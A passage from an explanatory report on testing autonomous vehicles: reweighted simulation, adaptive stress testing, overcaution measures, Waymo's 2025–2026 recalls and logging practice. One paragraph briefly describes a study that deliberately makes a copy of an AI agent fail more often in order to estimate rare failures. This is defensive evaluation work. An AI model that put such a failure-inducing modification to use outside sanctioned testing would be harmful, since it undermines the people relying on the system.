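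Longer drives are harder because the simulator has to correct for every altered move by every vehicle, and those corrections multiply together. According to Liu and Feng, the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handled only short scenes with few road users.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by altering traffic only at a few critical moments, when a trained network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a dangerous move. Everything else behaves naturally and needs no large correction. They trained the network only on critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

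On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with ordinary sampling and 91,000 with the new method. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 of the new method's harder tests, some 20,000 times its natural rate, but after weighting, the two methods' estimates agreed. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million.

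The traffic model covered other vehicles and the layout of the road. A child hidden behind a van has zero probability in such a model, so reweighting can't add that case to the tests.

### A crash rate for complete driving software

Some of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed examination that outside assessors would run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of prepared scenarios, similar to a driving test, with a reweighted estimate of the crash rate over whole trips. *Part II* (2026) applies both to Autoware, an open-source driving system.

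A traffic simulation has to include realistic driver mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, each human driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one small roundabout, a vehicle edging in at a particular position made Autoware replan its path and then get stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Elsewhere, the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction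 software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

The estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors, such as cameras missing a pedestrian, because the simulator gave Autoware the location of every object. The researchers had also tuned the model towards records like Michigan's, which weakens the close match with those records as evidence. The match doesn't show how real drivers would treat a robot car that hesitates in odd places.

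Another weakness is how the simulator chooses dangerous moments. It estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash by putting a model of a human driver in the robot's place, so it concentrates on situations that are hard for people. Yet Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A modest number of runs could miss failures in scenes that people find easy, as with the unsuspected fault in the earlier example.

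Liu and colleagues assume that passing one prepared scenario is evidence that the car would also pass similar ones, and they use this assumption to calculate how many scenarios they need. The roundabout fault in the same software is a counterexample, because it occurred only at one particular relative position.

Chance comes from the driving model as well as from traffic. Alpamayo 1.5 starts each path from random noise, so it could respond well to a scene a million times and badly once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of risk in AI agents. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample from the copy, and reweight the results to estimate the original's failure rate. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. None of their tests involved robots, but the same reweighting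 could apply to a driving model if its developer can calculate the probability of each output.

### Searching for failures without estimating their frequency

Adaptive stress testing has the narrower purpose of finding failures. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulation and scores higher if it causes a crash, especially through likely disturbances. If there is no crash, it loses more points the farther the vehicle was from crashing.

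Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on commercial truck-driving software, which is much harder to break than the simple driver models in most earlier studies. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. The agent can change the software's estimate of that vehicle's position, but not how the vehicle moves. As a second method, they trained a diffusion model, a type of network used to generate images, to produce varied sets of position errors that lead to crashes.

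| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

These percentages don't estimate how often the truck would crash on a road. Under the assumed errors, the 2,000 ordinary runs put the crash rate below about 0.15% per cut-in by the 3/n rule, so 94.6% overestimates it by a factor of more than 600. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws a general distinction between finding failures and estimating how often they occur, and notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the ways to fail.

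In the truck tests, for example, adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern, while the diffusion model's failures were more varied and much more probable. Warner and colleagues analysed nine collisions from the diffusion model. Four were physically unavoidable by the end because the truck would have needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. They attribute the other five to the planner.

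Even the probabilities attached to these failures are uncertain. Warner and colleagues assumed a required limit on position errors instead of measuring the truck's sensors. They set the typical error at 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and assessed the probability of the error at each moment separately. A collision required errors biased to the left for some time. Such a run is extremely improbable if errors are independent, but a misaligned sensor could produce one on every trip.

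A failure found in testing is useful even if nobody knows how often it would occur. Engineers can fix its cause and replay the scenario against every later version of the software. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, their trained agent still caused a collision in all 200 runs, so its attacks don't depend on one exact arrangement. At about 2 cents of computing per collision, a company could repeat this search after each change. Passing a replay would show that the old failure was gone, but the new version might have a different one.

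### Five places to run a test

Testers can put the same hazard in front of a robot in several settings, each of which leaves out something different.

| Setting | What it can show | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Whether real sensors, software and brakes respond in time | Few runs, dummies in place of people, staged situations |
| Simulation | Failure rates over many runs in which traffic reacts to the robot | Wrong traffic model, unrealistic images |
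| Edited real scenes | Whether adding a hazard changes the plan | Editing flaws, and often only one plan per scene |
| Replay of recorded crashes | Whether the robot would have avoided a crash that really happened | Guesswork about how other people would have reacted |
| Shadow mode | How often the software would respond in ordinary traffic | Few hazards, and no view of what its own actions would lead to |

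On a track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. A low robotic platform that the car could safely drive over carried a dummy child across the road. Another carried a dummy car turning left across the Tesla's path. The Tesla avoided a collision in all five runs of each scenario. If the five runs had been a random sample of the ways that scenario could unfold, five passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The researchers were demonstrating the procedure and made no broader claim for the car.

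Simulation can supply enough rare events to study, but errors in its traffic model carry over into the results. If children run out ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated number of collisions with them will be ten times too low. More runs would only narrow the error bar around the wrong figure. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that simulated attackers may also behave unrealistically before a crash, driving aggressively without ever making an emergency response. A real driver who cuts in too closely often notices and swerves back. A simulator without that response would exaggerate the crash rate, and cars trained in it might become too timid around other drivers. The paper's system looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide how each road user behaves.

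Unrealistic images can bias a test in either direction. A rendered child with crisp edges may be easier to detect than a real one in rain, so the test can overlook failures that would occur on the road. An odd texture may confuse a network that would have recognised a real child, producing a failure that would not occur there. Testers can check for this bias by staging the same scene on a track and in simulation, then comparing the distance at which the car starts to brake. ReactBench-AD's counterfactual pairs avoid most of this problem by keeping the real background, but they don't test what happens after the first plan.

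Replaying a recorded crash guarantees that the situation is possible, but once the robot brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording no longer shows how other road users would have acted. Records of human crashes also cover the situations that people handle badly, so they would not have led anyone to test whether a car stops at a green light for a vehicle waiting at red.

In shadow mode, new software receives live sensor data and records what it would do while a person or an older version drives. The data include real scenes as often as they naturally occur, so shadow mode is a cheap way to measure overreaction. It also makes decisions easier to judge. As Salako and Muhammad explain, if a decision doesn't affect what happens next, the rest of the recording can show whether it was right. But if a careful driver slows down well before a child appears, the child is never in danger,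 and the recording can't show whether the new software would have hit her.

### Testing for overcaution

Autoware's results show why testers need to count overreactions as well as collisions. Liu and colleagues recorded collisions and also graded how cautious each response was. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs. At a crosswalk it never hit anyone, and it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left before moving on. It avoided every vehicle that cut in, but overreacted in about four fifths of those runs. Making this software more cautious everywhere would worsen its behaviour in the scenarios where it already avoids collisions.

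A test for overcaution can start by pairing each dangerous scene with a similar harmless one, like the look-alikes in ReCogDrive's retraining. If a child steps into the road in one scene, a similar child should stand behind a fence or walk along the pavement in the other. Ordinary driving contains too few of these near-matches to reveal overcaution quickly. A robot that slows equally in both scenes may have noticed the child, but it hasn't distinguished danger from safety. Some slowing in the harmless scene can still be right, so testers need to decide in advance how much caution each scene justifies.

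Matched scenes don't occur at natural rates, so the tester also needs the number of unneeded braking events per hour of ordinary driving. Someone has to judge each event, because if the car braked and nothing happened, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use data logged before the intervention to simulate what would have happened if the car had carried on. The judgment depends on the simulation's assumptions about other people, so uncertain cases should stay marked as uncertain.

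A log also needs to record whether each error was a false alarm or a miss. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of them false alarms and two of them misses. If 50 of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 4% of them. Had the log recorded only "four failures", the miss rate could have been anything from zero to 8%. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to allow cautiously for such gaps can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

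Braking counts don't show when a robot fails to finish a trip, so a third measure is the share of trips it completes without help, along with the extra time they take. Liu and colleagues did not test effects on congestion, though they mention reports of Cruise robotaxis blocking junctions in San Francisco.

The last measure is the risk to whoever is behind. Suppose a robot car and a following car are both travelling at 50 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the robot brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the other car stops with about 8 metres to spare. If the robot brakes at 8, the other car hits it at about 25 km/h. Many crash statistics would attribute this crash to the following driver, which hides the risk the robot created. To measure that risk, a tester can place simulated followers behind every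 needless stop, with gaps and reaction times drawn from real traffic, and count the collisions.

### Two systems on one scorecard

The scorecard below compares two hypothetical systems. It assumes that each meets one real hazard per 1,000 hours, that one in ten missed hazards causes a serious injury, and that one in 10,000 needless hard stops causes one through a rear-end collision. It also assumes that the 2,000 hazardous scenes contain each type of hazard in the same proportion as on the road.

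| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in 2,000 hazardous scenes | 20 (1%) | 60 (3%) |
| Needless slowing in 2,000 matched harmless scenes | 600 (30%) | 100 (5%) |
| Needless hard stops per 1,000 hours | 20 | 1 |
| Trips completed without help | 97% | 99.5% |
| Extra journey time | 12% | 5% |
| Serious injuries from misses, per million hours | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Serious injuries from needless stops, per million hours | 2.0 | 0.1 |
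| Total serious injuries, per million hours | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The two systems injure almost the same number of people, and B strands fewer passengers. A test of misses alone would still rank A well ahead, because it has 20 misses to B's 60, a difference too large to be chance. Which system is safer depends on how often a needless hard stop causes a serious injury, and that is hard to measure. If one in 5,000 did, A's total would rise to 5.0 and B's to 3.2. If only one in 20,000 did, A's would be 2.0 and B's about 3.1. A is safer only if a miss is more than 950 times as likely as a needless hard stop to injure someone seriously.

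The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Most of B's victims are people the car failed to notice, many of them on foot, while most of A's are in vehicles behind the car. A regulator who sets a separate limit on the risk to pedestrians might reject B regardless of its total.

B may still be the better starting point. If the evidence scores in hazardous and harmless scenes follow bell curves of equal width, the first two rows imply that A's curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart and B's are 3.5. B is therefore more sensitive than A, but its alarm threshold is higher. If its developer lowered the threshold until B missed only 1% of hazards, as A does, B would slow needlessly in about 12% of the matched harmless scenes, compared with A's 30%. The developer would have to measure hard stops again before releasing B, because the scorecard doesn't show how many of the extra responses would be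 hard braking.

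## What deployed robotaxis show about missed hazards and needless stops

Robotaxi companies have several years of evidence from real streets on both missed hazards and needless stops. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and robotaxis have also blocked streets by stopping when they could safely have continued.

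### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo described these 13 events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. None caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

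Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, and on June 17 it filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and Waymo, which owns the cars, fixes them by updating their software. The July amendment to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated the whole fleet by June 29.

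*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. These were evidently the three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said were on Highway 101 near Burlingame. At about the same time, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic.

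The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Its spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had driven on them (listed in Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

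On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. The other covers junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars for that fault by November 6.

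Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each November recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the June figure and was probably carried over. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also cover the sixth. All of these totals count every car running the software, not just those that made the mistake.

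Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that entering a closure is safe. Even if the 24 events were independent, they would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. They were also clustered, with at least 15 falling on three days. After one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake there.

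It is harder to say whether the June fix helped. Waymo's filings list 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But the fleet had grown, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Nobody outside the company can work out whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

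### Three explanations for entering a closed lane

A car might fail to detect the cones and signs, detect them but fail to infer that the lane is closed, or recognize the closure and still plan a path through it. Each fault would appear differently in the car's log and need a different fix.

| Explanation | What the log would show | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | No cones or signs in the list of objects | Sensors and detection |
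| Misread | Cones in the list, but the lane marked as open | Training on how crews lay out closures |
| Detected, then ignored | Lane marked as closed, but the chosen path enters it | The planner's priorities |

The public record doesn't settle which of these happened. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which could mean that they never detected the signs or that they misread them. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards in the filing. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near a merge. That fits a planner avoiding nearby traffic, but a passenger can't tell what the software had detected.

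The cars may have detected the cones as things to steer around without recognising that together they closed the lane. In an ordinary lane change at 100 km/h, a car straddles the line between lanes for about 50 metres, far enough to reach at least one cone if the cones are 20 to 40 metres apart. Seven cars would probably not all have passed between the cones by luck. This inference is weak, because the cars may have slowed down first, and Waymo may not count a clipped cone as a collision.

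The June fix addressed both recognition and priorities, so it doesn't reveal the cause either. The November description that Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, also covers both. Waymo could test for each cause by replaying each event in simulation. If the car stayed out of the closure once engineers removed the competing hazard, priorities were at least part of the cause. If it stayed out once they marked the lane as closed in its internal map, recognition was at least part of the cause.

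### Flooded roads and school buses

Another Waymo recall involves a clearer case of a car detecting a hazard and driving on. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down could help only if the car then stopped before reaching the water. The case resembles the recognition-action gap found in vision-language-action models, though the filing doesn't identify what kind of software made the decision.

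The school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a remedy for hesitation can cause missed hazards. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they might be in its way and moved off while the lights were flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The feature for not blocking vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this problem, so testing the new prediction software alone might not have revealed the fault.

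Waymo finished installing its fix on November 17, 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand, while NHTSA had nearly twelve months of driving to draw on afterwards. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. But a child crossing in front of the bus is in the same danger whatever made the car move, so a complete remedy would have left few incidents of any kind.

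### Stalled cars and phantom braking

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars being unable to drive without working signals. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

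It is reasonable for a car to request confirmation at a dark signal, but this becomes a problem when hundreds of cars do it at once. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 4. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. Hiring more staff would help, but Waymo also said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer checks.

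Stopped robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews. Between January and early August 2023, when both Waymo and Cruise were operating in the city, the San Francisco Fire Department logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. The total includes both overreactions and missed hazards, because some cars stopped in front of fire engines while others drove into emergency scenes.

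Sudden braking can also cause collisions. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise after three collisions in which a robotaxi braked hard and was hit from behind by another vehicle. Cruise recalled about 1,200 vehicles over the problem in August 2024.

Needless braking draws many more complaints from owners of ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, who call it phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. By May it had 758 complaints. Also in February, it opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. It later extended the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles.

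These figures show that the problem is widespread, but we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them. The initial Tesla total is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars. But many drivers never complain, and Tesla owners reported that their cars often braked this way several times in one drive, so the number of events could be far higher. Some complaints may describe braking for a hazard that the driver hadn't noticed. A robotaxi company can estimate the rate much more accurately because it has a recording of every stop.

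The rates for one kind of vehicle also don't apply directly to the other. A driver can usually cancel a phantom stop by pressing the accelerator, but an empty robotaxi has no one to do this. However, a driverless car can use more sensors to check whether an obstacle is real.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Rivers reports that Waymo's latest figure, from September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers described the method behind such comparisons in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025, with rates for human drivers in the same areas, estimated mainly from police records. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

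| Crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |

The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare even over 56.7 million miles. Its lower end would still be a large improvement.

An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. If the expected number were exact, a count of two would imply a reduction of 72% to 99%. Both claims were still open at the time. Liability claims also depend on fault, so they tend to leave out a passenger hurt when another driver ran into a robotaxi that had braked needlessly.

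Waymo contributed to both studies and has an interest in the results. Its crash reports to NHTSA are public, so outsiders can check that part of the comparison. The human benchmark requires more judgement, because police never hear about many minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the always-attentive driver that Waymo uses in simulation.

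The comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers ordinary streets, and its data end ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so neither result shows how well robotaxis handle freeway roadworks.

Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose human drivers would cause 20 serious injuries over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet causes 3, a reduction of 85%. Suppose the fleet also enters 25 closed work zones, and 1 entry in 50 seriously injures a worker. That adds an average of 0.5 serious injuries, and the overall reduction is still more than 82%. But if human drivers would have seriously injured only 0.1 road workers over the same distance, the workers now face five times the risk. The comparison also leaves out entries that injure nobody.

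Waymo's safety claims and the DMV's order are therefore compatible. The fleet may well prevent many injuries overall while putting one group of people in more danger, and the regulator could remove that danger by restricting freeway driving without giving up the benefit on city streets. The restriction also has a safety downside if some passengers take a human-driven car on the freeway instead. The size of that downside depends on how robotaxis compare with human drivers on freeways, which can't be determined from the city street data.

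### What operators should log

When a car misses a hazard, its software usually doesn't register the miss, so a log that records only detections will omit the most important failures. An operator therefore needs evidence from outside the car's live decisions, such as police citations, passengers' complaints and road authorities' lists of planned closures. Comparing the closure lists with the cars' routes would show when a car entered a planned closure, even if its software had marked the lane as open. A slower, more capable model can also review recordings later, including a random sample of drives in which nothing seemed to happen.

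| Event | What to record | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Closest distance, speed, and how hard the car had to brake | Dangerous misses that didn't end in a collision |
| Unneeded braking | What triggered it, how hard the car braked, and the gap behind | False alarms and the risk of a rear-end collision |
| Remote-help request | Reason, place, waiting time and the answer | Excess caution and staff overload |
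| Hazard handled correctly | Type of hazard and the car's response | The total needed to turn failures into a rate |

Operators need a definition of a near miss that software can apply, such as how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of an obstacle. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop within 20 metres. An operator might save every case above 4 m/s², whether or not the car braked in time. In closed lanes, a car can pass a worker at high speed without either having to react, so the operator could instead record the car's speed and its distance from the nearest person.

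Remote-help requests show whether the cars ask for help too often. If staff tell the car to go ahead in 999 of 1,000 cases and each request takes 20 seconds, preventing one mistake takes about five and a half hours of waiting across the fleet. That may be worthwhile to keep a car out of a fire scene, but hardly to prevent a wrong turn.

The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect, because nobody files a report when a car passes roadworks correctly. Eleven entries in 1,000 closures would be a failure rate of 1.1%, but 11 in 100,000 would be 0.011%. Regulators could ask for the total number of closures encountered along with the list of failures.

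### From one event to a permanent test

An operator's quickest response is to keep cars away from the danger. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid fast roads that were likely to be under water. Restrictions like these reduce how often the fleet meets a hazard but don't make the cars better at handling it, so they make sense as a stopgap while engineers look for the cause.

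The school-bus case took longer. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, though police had not cited it. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo began installing a fix on November 5, 44 days after the first event. At least some of the 12 citations came before the cars involved had the fix, the last of them on November 14. Waymo did not file the recall until December, so a recall's date can be a poor guide to when the cars were changed.

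To prevent a repeat, engineers first have to turn the event into a requirement broad enough to cover its variations. "Do not enter Highway 101 near Burlingame when it is closed" would be too narrow. A better version might allow a car to enter a lane closed by cones in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, and require it to slow sharply and call for help if it does. It also needs a limit on overreaction, for example that the car may refuse an open lane beside cones in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. (These figures are invented.)

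Engineers can then turn the recording into a set of training cases by rebuilding the scene in simulation and varying the spacing of the cones, the light, the speed and the traffic at the merge. They also need harmless scenes that look similar, such as cones along the hard shoulder or stacked on the back of a lorry. Crews sometimes use cones to guide traffic into a temporary lane, and a car that learned to avoid every gap between cones might stop instead of entering it.

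Engineers can also turn the same event into a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. They should run it on every new version of the software, even when a change seems unrelated, since the school-bus fault appeared after a change to prediction. The test should include variations of the event that they kept out of training, or it may show only that the network has memorised the original scene. It should also check the outcome, which here is whether the car stays stopped until the bus's lights stop flashing. If it checked only whether the car still moves off to avoid blocking the bus, it would pass software that moves off for some other reason.

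The DMV says its freeway restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Replaying the 24 known entries would be a start, but the cars failed again after an earlier fix. Driving the new software past real closures with a trained person at the wheel would give stronger evidence. If the old version entered 1 closure in 1,000, the new one would have to encounter about 3,000 without entering any to show with 95% confidence that it was better. Because software that treats every cone as a closure could also meet that standard, Waymo would need to count how often the car braked or left an open lane for no reason.
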